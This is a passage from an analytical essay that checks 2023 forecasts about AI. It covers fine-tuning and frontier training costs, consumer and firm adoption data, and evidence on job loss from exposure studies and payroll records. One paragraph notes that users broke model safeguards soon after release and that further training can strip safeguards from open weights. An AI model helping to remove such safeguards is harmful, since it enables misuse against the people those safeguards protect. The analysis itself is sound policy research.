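The technique has changed little. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) combines low-rank adaptation with 4-bit storage, as Dettmers and colleagues did, to train a general language model to describe what proteins do. It notes that one ordinary graphics card is enough for a model with several billion weights. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model needs about 12 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming cards have.

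Larger models need more hardware. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 200 gigabytes before training starts, so it needs at least five of the 48-gigabyte cards. Bengio's description of fine-tuning as "very cheap" still holds for models that a hobbyist would choose, but fine-tuning an open model close to the frontier requires buying or renting a server. Even that costs very little compared with training such a model from scratch.

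People can also copy abilities from a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers, which engineers call distillation. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example, and most of its budget went on buying the answers. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, answers that cost Stanford $500 would cost about $6 two years later.

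In September 2023, Amodei predicted that for three or four years the largest models would become a little more expensive to run, or somewhat cheaper if engineers found better designs. He reasoned that when a developer uses $n$ times as much computing for training, the model should become only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. A hundred times the computing would then give a model about ten times as large, while hardware was also getting faster.

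Epoch AI's figures are for a fixed level of ability, so they do not show what the newest models cost to run. What AISI's testers spent in 2026 suggests that demanding work on the best models is still expensive. For Alpaca, too, running costs mattered more than the price of tuning. The Stanford team soon took its public demo offline, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

### The cost of training frontier models

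Bengio's $100 million was a 2023 price, and Amodei expected it to rise quickly. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that its next frontier model would require $1 billion over 18 months, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. Six days after Warner's hearing, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview in which Amodei said the most expensive models at the time cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to make models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. The Decoder reported that in 2024 he said the models then in training already cost closer to $1 billion.

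Companies rarely publish these costs, so the figures are outside estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, in which the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released from that year's work, including GPT-4.5, so none of them can have cost a billion. Amodei had predicted that costs would rise tenfold in one year and up to a hundredfold in two. The known increase is about tenfold in a little over three years, though a company could have done a larger run in secret.

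Amodei was closer to the truth about total spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although that figure covers the whole company, not one model. Anthropic's stock-market filing allows for up to $567 billion in spending on computing, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

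A forecast that extended the existing trend did better than Amodei's. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Known costs have risen at about the lower end of that rate. The paper dates from June 2024 and drew on an extra year of evidence, so the comparison is a little unfair to Amodei.

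### Tuning or prompting?

LeCun told Warner in September 2023 that the released systems were "not particularly useful" until somebody customised them for a particular field. This fairly described the original LLaMA, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. People had to tune it to make it behave like a chatbot, which is how Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were made. Llama 2 included a version that Meta had already tuned for conversation. From then on, people could often get what they wanted from an open model by prompting it, as they already did with ChatGPT.

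In his 2023 interview, Amodei also advised company founders to give a model long documents to read and let it search large databases. A lawyer could upload a contract and ask for its five most unusual terms without training anything. Hu and colleagues still reported that GPT-3 did reasonably well with a few examples in the prompt but significantly better after tuning. Tuning may be worth the effort for a specialised job such as labelling proteins.

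The evidence on how often people use models tuned by outsiders is indirect. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of ready-made low-rank updates on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face, but a large supply does not show that people use them heavily. Tuning by outsiders probably matters most for images. The Google memo described hobbyists making models for anime and landscapes, and people have also tuned image models to produce sexual deepfakes. For text, people have probably relied mainly on prompting, because it needs no equipment and works on the newest models as soon as they come out.

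Much harmful use also seems to require no fine-tuning. In the senators' example from June 2023, LLaMA wrote a fraudulent note to a parent when somebody asked for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported in November that users had broken the safeguards of many models, both closed and open, within days or weeks of release. But further training can remove the safeguards in released weights, so cheap fine-tuning does add to the risk.

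Bengio was therefore right about the price of fine-tuning, but many wrongdoers did not need to fine-tune a model. Ending large open releases, as he proposed, would have prevented outsiders from tuning such models privately. It would not have stopped people from misusing a closed model by typing a request.

| Speaker | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
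| Google researcher (leaked memo) | May 2023 | Laboratory (employee) | Many cheap tunings will make up for a small model's size | None stated; end of 2024 from context | Not borne out |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Academic | People can tune a released model to a new task very cheaply | November 2024, from context | Borne out |
| Warner, relaying Prabhakar | September 2023 | Legislator | LLaMA lets newcomers in for pennies on the dollar | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score |
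| LeCun | September 2023 | Laboratory executive | Released models need customising before they are useful | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Amodei | September 2023 | Laboratory executive | Models will cost about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | End of 2024 and end of 2025 | Partly borne out; costs rose, but far more slowly |
| Amodei | September 2023 | Laboratory executive | The largest models will not become much more expensive to run | Three to four years | Not yet due |

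## How fast people and firms adopted generative AI

By late 2023 anyone with an internet connection could use generative AI by typing a request, so the cost of adapting a model was no longer the main obstacle. Forecasters had to judge how quickly people and firms would adopt it, but they often used "adoption" for three different things: a person trying a chatbot, a firm reporting that it uses AI (perhaps because one employee writes adverts with it), or people doing a noticeable share of their work with it. Only the last kind can make an economy grow faster.

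### The 2023 forecasts

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues wrote in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a Goldman Sachs report, that AI could eventually raise annual world output by 7 percent. They based this on labour savings, new jobs, and higher output from workers who kept their jobs. For the United States, Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* reports that they expected AI to raise annual labour productivity growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points for a decade, compared with average growth of 1.3 percent in the ten years to 2022. Hatzius and colleagues warned that the result depended on what AI could do and how fast firms adopted it, so their estimate is more useful for judging the value of widespread adoption than its timing.

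In October 2023, Goldman's economists put dates on their forecast, expecting AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, and said companies would need time to adopt it, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveyed 803 companies in 45 economies for *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023). Nearly 75 percent expected to adopt AI by 2027. The companies estimated that machines of all kinds already did 34 percent of business tasks and would do 42 percent by 2027. Employers had overestimated the pace of automation before. In 2020 they expected machines to do 47 percent of tasks within five years, but by 2023 the share had risen by only one point.

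In June, the consultancy McKinsey built scenarios from assumptions about how the technology would develop, when it would become cheaper than labour, and how long firms would take to install it. Its report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, concluded that machines could take over half of what people now do at work sometime between 2030 and 2060. The midpoint, 2045, was about ten years sooner than McKinsey's previous estimate. The firm also identified 63 uses that could together be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The Hindu reported McKinsey's estimate that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year to labour productivity until the early 2040s.

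### ChatGPT and personal use

ChatGPT's weekly users grew about tenfold in under three years. It had 100 million in November 2023, according to *ChatGPT's user base nears one billion weekly and counting*, an unverified web summary. In August 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said it was about to reach 700 million, four times the number a year earlier (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). That implies about 175 million in August 2024, which fits the earlier number. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and passed a billion in mid-2026. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), so even the company with the best data expected somewhat faster growth than it got.

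American polls also show use rising, but they report different levels. The Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University poll (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), found in May 2026 that 65 percent had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Asking only about the past week should produce a lower figure, so the two polls probably reached different people or described the tools differently.

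Far fewer people used AI nearly every day. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that, in polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. This is a very fast rise, but most users were still occasional ones. About one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users was paying for a subscription in February. In the Elon poll, 39 percent of language-model users thought they were growing too dependent on the tools for answers, although this does not measure how much work they do with them.

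### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The longest official record for firms comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and returns to each one every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at the start to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

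In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because of the new wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising under the new question from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again to comply with an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The share was 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two surveys, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

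Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 41 percent in October. The boom in business use had therefore not ended in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart, based on the old question, in which large firms' use of AI seemed to be falling.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, which produces thousands of forecasts that can be checked. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these forecasts with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and has lately been close to their expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. Two years later,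 just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and about 21 percent did.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average. That is a good result when a fifth of firms use AI, but in 2023, when fewer than one in twenty did, an error of that size would have been nearly half the share of firms using AI.

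### Why the surveys disagree

Around the beginning of 2025, the share of American firms using AI was about 9 percent by the Census Bureau's estimate and 72 percent by McKinsey's, according to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*

Part of the gap comes from the meaning of "use". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, contrasts a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated customer service. The Census Bureau's old question was likely to count only the first. Ramp, a corporate payment card provider, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that back-office work such as accounting matters just as much. A Census economist, however, opposed the new wording because it broke the continuity of the data. Ramp also publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay for AI, which was more than half as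 of September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The index misses free tools and AI built into other software, but Ramp's customers are probably keener on new technology than most firms.

The measured adoption rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by size, because most firms are small and most large firms adopt early. If one firm with 910 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, only 10 percent of firms use AI, but that firm employs 91 percent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026 used AI, or 32 percent when each firm was weighted by its number of employees.

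Even the weighted figure is lower than what workers report. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a population survey in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. To see why this is odd, let firm $j$ have $n_j$ workers, let $a_j$ be 1 if the firm reports using AI and 0 if it does not, and let $s_j$ be the share of its workers who use it. The weighted share of firms, $E$, and the share of workers, $W$, are

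$$E=\frac{\sum_j n_j a_j}{\sum_j n_j},\qquad W=\frac{\sum_j n_j s_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

If every firm answered accurately, $s_j$ would be zero wherever $a_j$ is zero, so $W$ could not be larger than $E$. But $W$ is 41% and $E$ is 32%. The two surveys cover slightly different workers, since the Census Bureau surveys only businesses with employees, but a gap this wide suggests that many people use AI at work without their employer counting it, or even knowing. The share of workers who do this must be larger than the nine-point difference, because not everybody uses AI in the firms that said yes.

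Surveys of executives give the highest figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms were actively using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Who answered | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, Census Bureau | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
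| The same firms, weighted by employees | The same | The same | 32% |
| US workers, cited by Allen | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp's customers | Paying an AI company | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Executives in four countries, Yotzov and colleagues | The firm actively uses AI | Published early 2026 | 69% |

### Productivity so far

Most firms that use AI have not yet changed much. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives might not notice a gain of a fraction of a percent, so a small effect is possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

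The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a point a year. That is about a third of the rate Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 and within McKinsey's range of 0.1 to 0.6 points. If Goldman's ten-year period began in 2023 and AI added almost nothing in the first three years, it would have to add more than two points a year over the remaining seven to reach Goldman's average.

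In 2024 Joseph Briggs, who worked on both of Goldman Sachs' 2023 forecasts, did not expect a large effect on productivity until firms used AI much more in regular production, according to the bank's *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*. Investment in generative AI had boomed by then, but building data centres does not mean that firms are getting more work done with them. Highfill and Samuels also used the reasons firms gave in a 2019 survey for adopting AI to check whether early adopters got what they wanted from it. They found that AI use was associated with heavier spending on research, but found few other clear links in the industry statistics.

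### Ding's argument about China

In his written testimony to the Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding argued that slow adoption matters because a country's long-run growth depends more on its capacity to spread inventions through its economy than on its capacity to invent. He said analysts overrated the Soviet Union after World War II because they looked at its science and missed how poorly its economy absorbed new technology. He thought China had the same "diffusion deficit".

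He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into those that reflect invention and those that reflect spread. China's average rank was 13.8 on invention and 47.2 on spread, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. He also noted that more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. To gauge how widely each country could train competent AI engineers, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. He considered the technologies that China had spread very well, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, to be exceptions.

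The university count is the weakest part, because it ignores how many engineers each university trains. Ding also relied on his own judgement to divide the indicators within the index. The larger problem is that all these figures date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT. They describe a general pattern of slow adoption, which Ding assumed would carry over to language models. His only evidence on language models was what he called preliminary research, which suggested that Chinese developers were struggling to make them cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses.

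That obstacle has shrunk. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers now give away capable models that cost very little to run, as the British testers found when they compared prices. It is unclear whether small Chinese firms use them. Finding out would take a Chinese survey that asked firms the same question as the Census Bureau, with the same two-week window, since a change of wording alone nearly doubled the American figure. Counts of chatbot users would not answer this, because China's success with consumer apps was never in dispute. The quality of Chinese models does not settle it either, since a country can be strong at inventing and still have the deficit that Ding described.

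The American record does support his more general point that technologies like AI take time to spread. Even in the country he ranked well ahead, only about a quarter of firms report using AI almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Jensen told the same hearing that people and bureaucracy would limit what AI could do for intelligence agencies, and compared a model in untrained hands to "a magic box". Businesses seem to have had a similar experience.

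### Who expected the split?

The forecasters said much more about firms and economic growth than about how many people would use a chatbot. McKinsey came closest to describing both fast uptake by individuals and slow change in firms. In its announcement, it said workers in many industries had already discovered what the tools could do, while its scenarios put the midpoint for automating half of work activities more than twenty years away. Goldman's October forecast and Ding's testimony correctly predicted slow change in firms, but neither gave a checkable figure for personal use.

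The World Economic Forum's forecast, based on a survey of employers, has another year to run. Those employers averaged about 14,000 workers each, so the fairest comparison is with firms of 250 or more workers in the Census Bureau's data. If use among those firms keeps growing at its 2026 pace, it will reach about 60 percent by the end of 2027, and surveys with looser definitions of use already report rates near 70 percent. Whether the forecast comes true may therefore depend on how use is defined.

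| Forecaster | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Bank | AI could add about 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth | A decade | Not yet due; little sign of it so far |
| World Economic Forum | May 2023 | International body, from employers' plans | Nearly 75% of surveyed companies will adopt AI | 2027 | Not yet due |
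| World Economic Forum | May 2023 | International body, from employers' plans | Machines will do 42% of business tasks | 2027 | Not yet due |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | Consultancy | Half of work activities could be automated | 2030 to 2060 | Not yet due |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | Consultancy | Generative AI could be worth $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year | None | Too vague to score |
| US firms, in the Census Bureau's survey | Third quarter of 2023 | Businesses | The share of firms using AI will grow by more than a quarter | Six months | Partly borne out; it grew by 14% |
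| Ding | September 2023 | Academic | China will spread AI through its economy more slowly than the United States | None | Too vague to score |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2023 | Bank | Firms will adopt slowly, with no measurable effect on US growth before 2027 | End of 2026 | Borne out, judging by executives' reports |

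## Job loss

Only about a quarter of American firms report using AI, so the technology has had limited scope to destroy jobs. Most of the 2023 job forecasts ignored adoption and estimated how many people AI would affect from what it could do, and few gave a date.

### Fears, reassurance and one company's plan

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. He later told Altman that he was thinking of the long term, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. In September he spoke again of "massive unemployment" but said that the hearing did not deal with it directly, according to Miller's transcript.

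Altman expected a significant effect on jobs but thought its form was very hard to predict. He described GPT-4 as good at "tasks, not jobs", and said people were already using it to do parts of their work faster. He also said it would automate some jobs entirely and create others that OpenAI believed would be much better. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said AI would change every job, eliminating a few, creating new ones and transforming many more. Marcus said new technologies had always brought new jobs before, but he thought this one would be different. He did not think anybody knew whether that would take 10 years or 100.

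Montgomery's company, IBM, had already made a more precise forecast. On 1 May its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or pause hiring for back-office work such as human resources. About 26,000 people did such jobs there, and he could see AI and automation replacing 30 percent of them, or about 7,800, within five years.

In September 2023 Marco Rubio of Florida, the senior Republican on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, said that globalisation and automation had already put people out of work and caused resentment, and that AI could do the same "by times-infinity". According to the committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), he also warned that AI might reach professions that education had so far protected. He pointed to the 2023 Hollywood strike, where screenwriters and actors feared replacement. Senator Angus King of Maine told the same hearing that "one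 person's productivity is another person's job loss".

### How researchers score exposure

The most quoted figures in 2023 came from studies of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best known is *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each one, without the recipient noticing or minding any difference in the result.

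A task counted as directly exposed (E1) if a chatbot alone could save that much time. It counted as exposed with extra software (E2) if the saving depended on tools that somebody could build around the model. Everything else was unexposed (E0). Human raters and GPT-4 both did the labelling. Eloundou and colleagues then gave each occupation three scores, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of its tasks with those labels:

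$$\alpha = E_1,\qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2,\qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

In a hypothetical occupation with ten equally important tasks, a chatbot can halve the time for two, extra software could halve it for another four, and the remaining four are manual. The occupation's exposure scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so a journalist could accurately call it 20 percent or 60 percent exposed.

The published results vary just as widely. On the middle score, $\beta$, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. When human raters considered the chatbot alone, only 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed, but when they included every kind of added software, the figure was as high as 49 percent.

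The labels are also uncertain. The raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations. When all three labels were counted separately, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 66 percent of the time. Barbers scored as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues called curious. They said they were not predicting when firms would adopt the technology, and that their measure did not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one.

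For the Goldman Sachs estimate, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used the same database differently. They judged that AI could perform 13 of 39 kinds of work activity, up to the fourth of seven levels of difficulty, and assumed it could not automate jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour. On those assumptions, they estimated that AI could do about a quarter of current work in the United States, including 46 percent in office administration and 44 percent in law but only 6 percent in construction. They extended the method to the rest of the world and estimated that AI could do 18 percent of all work, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

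The word "equivalent" means that the figure adds up parts of jobs. Four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one job, even if all four stay employed. Yet within days SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) told human-resources managers that Goldman's economists predicted the jobs "could be eliminated", although it added that new jobs have usually made up for such losses. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* also reported that up to 300 million jobs could be lost. Goldman Sachs' own summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, had warned that not all automated work would lead to layoffs.

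Hatzius and colleagues estimated how many jobs AI would replace, but only as an illustration. They assumed that AI would replace a job if at least half its weighted tasks were exposed, and assist the worker if 10 to 49 percent were. This put 7 percent of American jobs in the replaced group, 63 percent in the assisted group and 30 percent in neither. A cutoff other than 50 percent would have changed the estimate of lost jobs.

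International bodies' predictions were closer to Altman's than to Blumenthal's. In *Generative AI and jobs*, a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) predicted that generative AI would overwhelmingly assist workers. They expected most of the disruption in clerical work, which employs many women. The study's figure for automation in high-income countries was 5.5 percent of total employment, according to UN DESA's *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*. The *OECD Employment Outlook 2023*, published in July, put 27 percent of jobs in OECD countries in occupations at high risk of automation. That figure is much higher partly because it covers every automating technology, including robots.

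### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Estimating job losses from exposure requires at least three more numbers: the share of workers whose firms adopt AI, the share of exposed work those firms hand over to it, and how much sales grow if the work becomes cheaper. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

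Suppose a share $e$ of an occupation's working time is exposed, a share $a$ of its workers are in firms that adopt AI, and those firms hand over a share $h$ of the exposed time. The occupation then needs $x = e \times a \times h$ less labour for the same output. Suppose also that wages make up 60 percent of costs, that firms pass all their savings on to customers, and that sales rise by $\eta$ percent for every 1 percent cut in price. The change in employment is

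$$\Delta = (1-x)(1+0.6\,\eta\,x)-1$$

The numbers in the table are invented, and every row describes an occupation with 50 percent exposure. With $e=0.5$, $a=0.4$ and $h=0.25$, the labour saved is 5 percent. Employment falls by 3.6 percent if $\eta$ is 0.5, but rises by 0.7 percent if $\eta$ is 2, because the extra sales slightly outweigh the labour saved.

| Workers in firms that adopt | Exposed time handed over | Labour saved | Jobs if sales respond weakly ($\eta=0.5$) | Jobs if sales respond strongly ($\eta=2$) |
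|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 5% | −3.6% | +0.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | −15.2% | −0.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | −42.5% | −20.0% |

The same score is therefore consistent with a small gain in jobs or the loss of two in five. The calculation leaves out new occupations, which Hatzius and colleagues considered the main source of long-run job growth, and the possibility that firms keep the savings as profit. It also assumes that AI does not improve in range or quality, so $e$ stays the same.

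### What employers expected

The World Economic Forum avoided this chain of assumptions by asking employers for their plans. Its *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023) reported that employers expected to create 69 million jobs and eliminate 83 million within five years, a net loss of 14 million, or 2 percent of the 673 million jobs the data covered.

People often quoted those numbers in discussions of AI, but the numbers cover job changes from every cause. Employers named the move to green energy and the relocation of supply chains among the main sources of new jobs, and inflation and slow growth among the main threats, according to the press release in eTrade for all's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023). The World Economic Forum reported that employers expected every technology except robots to create more jobs than it destroyed. So a loss of 14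 million jobs by the end of 2027 would not confirm a forecast of losses from AI.

### American payroll records

The most detailed evidence on what has happened since comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by the $\beta$ score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

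The sample showed no sign of widespread displacement. Average employment rose by about 6 percent between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure, a 19 percent shortfall, is the gap between the number of young people in the exposed jobs and the number there would have been if those jobs had grown like the less exposed ones (89 against 110, from a starting level of 100). It is not the probability that an exposed young worker lost a job. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

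The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to hand over a task or to get help with it. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percent lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks, while getting help had no clear effect. This is the best evidence in the study that AI itself plays a part, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously be worse in occupations where people hand over more tasks to AI.

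A small percentage cut in an occupation's jobs can mean a much larger percentage cut among its youngest workers. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of a firm's staff and the firm cuts jobs only by not replacing them, a 2 percent cut in headcount removes a fifth of the young workers. In the ADP sample, this age group is just under a tenth of all employees, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap of 21 percentage points, the lost jobs would be at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample ($0.21 \times 0.57 \times 0.10$), about a sixth of the 7 percent in Goldman's illustration.

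### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One rival explanation is interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Another is that firms, especially in technology, hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Either could reduce the hiring of young office workers even if AI had no effect.

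Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives their estimates of how much less employment grew for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The estimates use firms with records back to 2018, and the ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

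| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms. Leaving out computer occupations or technology companies also changes little. Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remaining gap could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's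 effect. They also found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree. Both readings fit the data, and the true figure may lie anywhere between them.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations, relative to unexposed ones, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to the middle of 2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018–2019 level, and the other 17 came after November 2022. Over-hiring in the pandemic cannot easily explain those 17 points, because a correction would have stopped at the earlier level.

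The controls do not address the timing of the decline, which gives some reason to doubt that AI was the main cause. The gap began to open in 2023, when fewer than one in twenty American firms used AI. It reached 15 percent by July 2025 and grew by only four more points in the next eleven months, while the share of firms using AI kept rising. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the gap to widen faster as adoption spread. AI could still have played a part from the start, because large firms adopted it earlier and ADP's sample has many of them, and some firms may have cut hiring in anticipation. But the timing suggests that something else contributed to the early part of the decline.

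ADP's payroll sample may also exaggerate the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations. For the youngest workers, that gap from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In ADP's data, it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite government administrative records, analysed by Tucker (2026), that show a pattern similar to ADP's by age and industry.

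### Evidence from other designs and countries

Studies that rank occupations by exposure to AI cannot separate its effects from those of anything else that affects the same occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several that combine exposure scores with employment records. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing weakens the case that AI caused the falls, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

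*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Some employers encouraged chatbot use and others did not, so the study could compare changes in pay and hours between similar workers at the two kinds of employer. It found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and its estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. This design comes closer to isolating the effect of AI than a ranking of occupations does. But the data run only to 2024, and because the survey covered people who already had jobs, it would largely miss young people whom firms never hired.

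Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out a further weakness in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. Firms choose whether to adopt, and a growing firm may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire. Firms that do not adopt may also lose business to those that do, which would distort the comparison.

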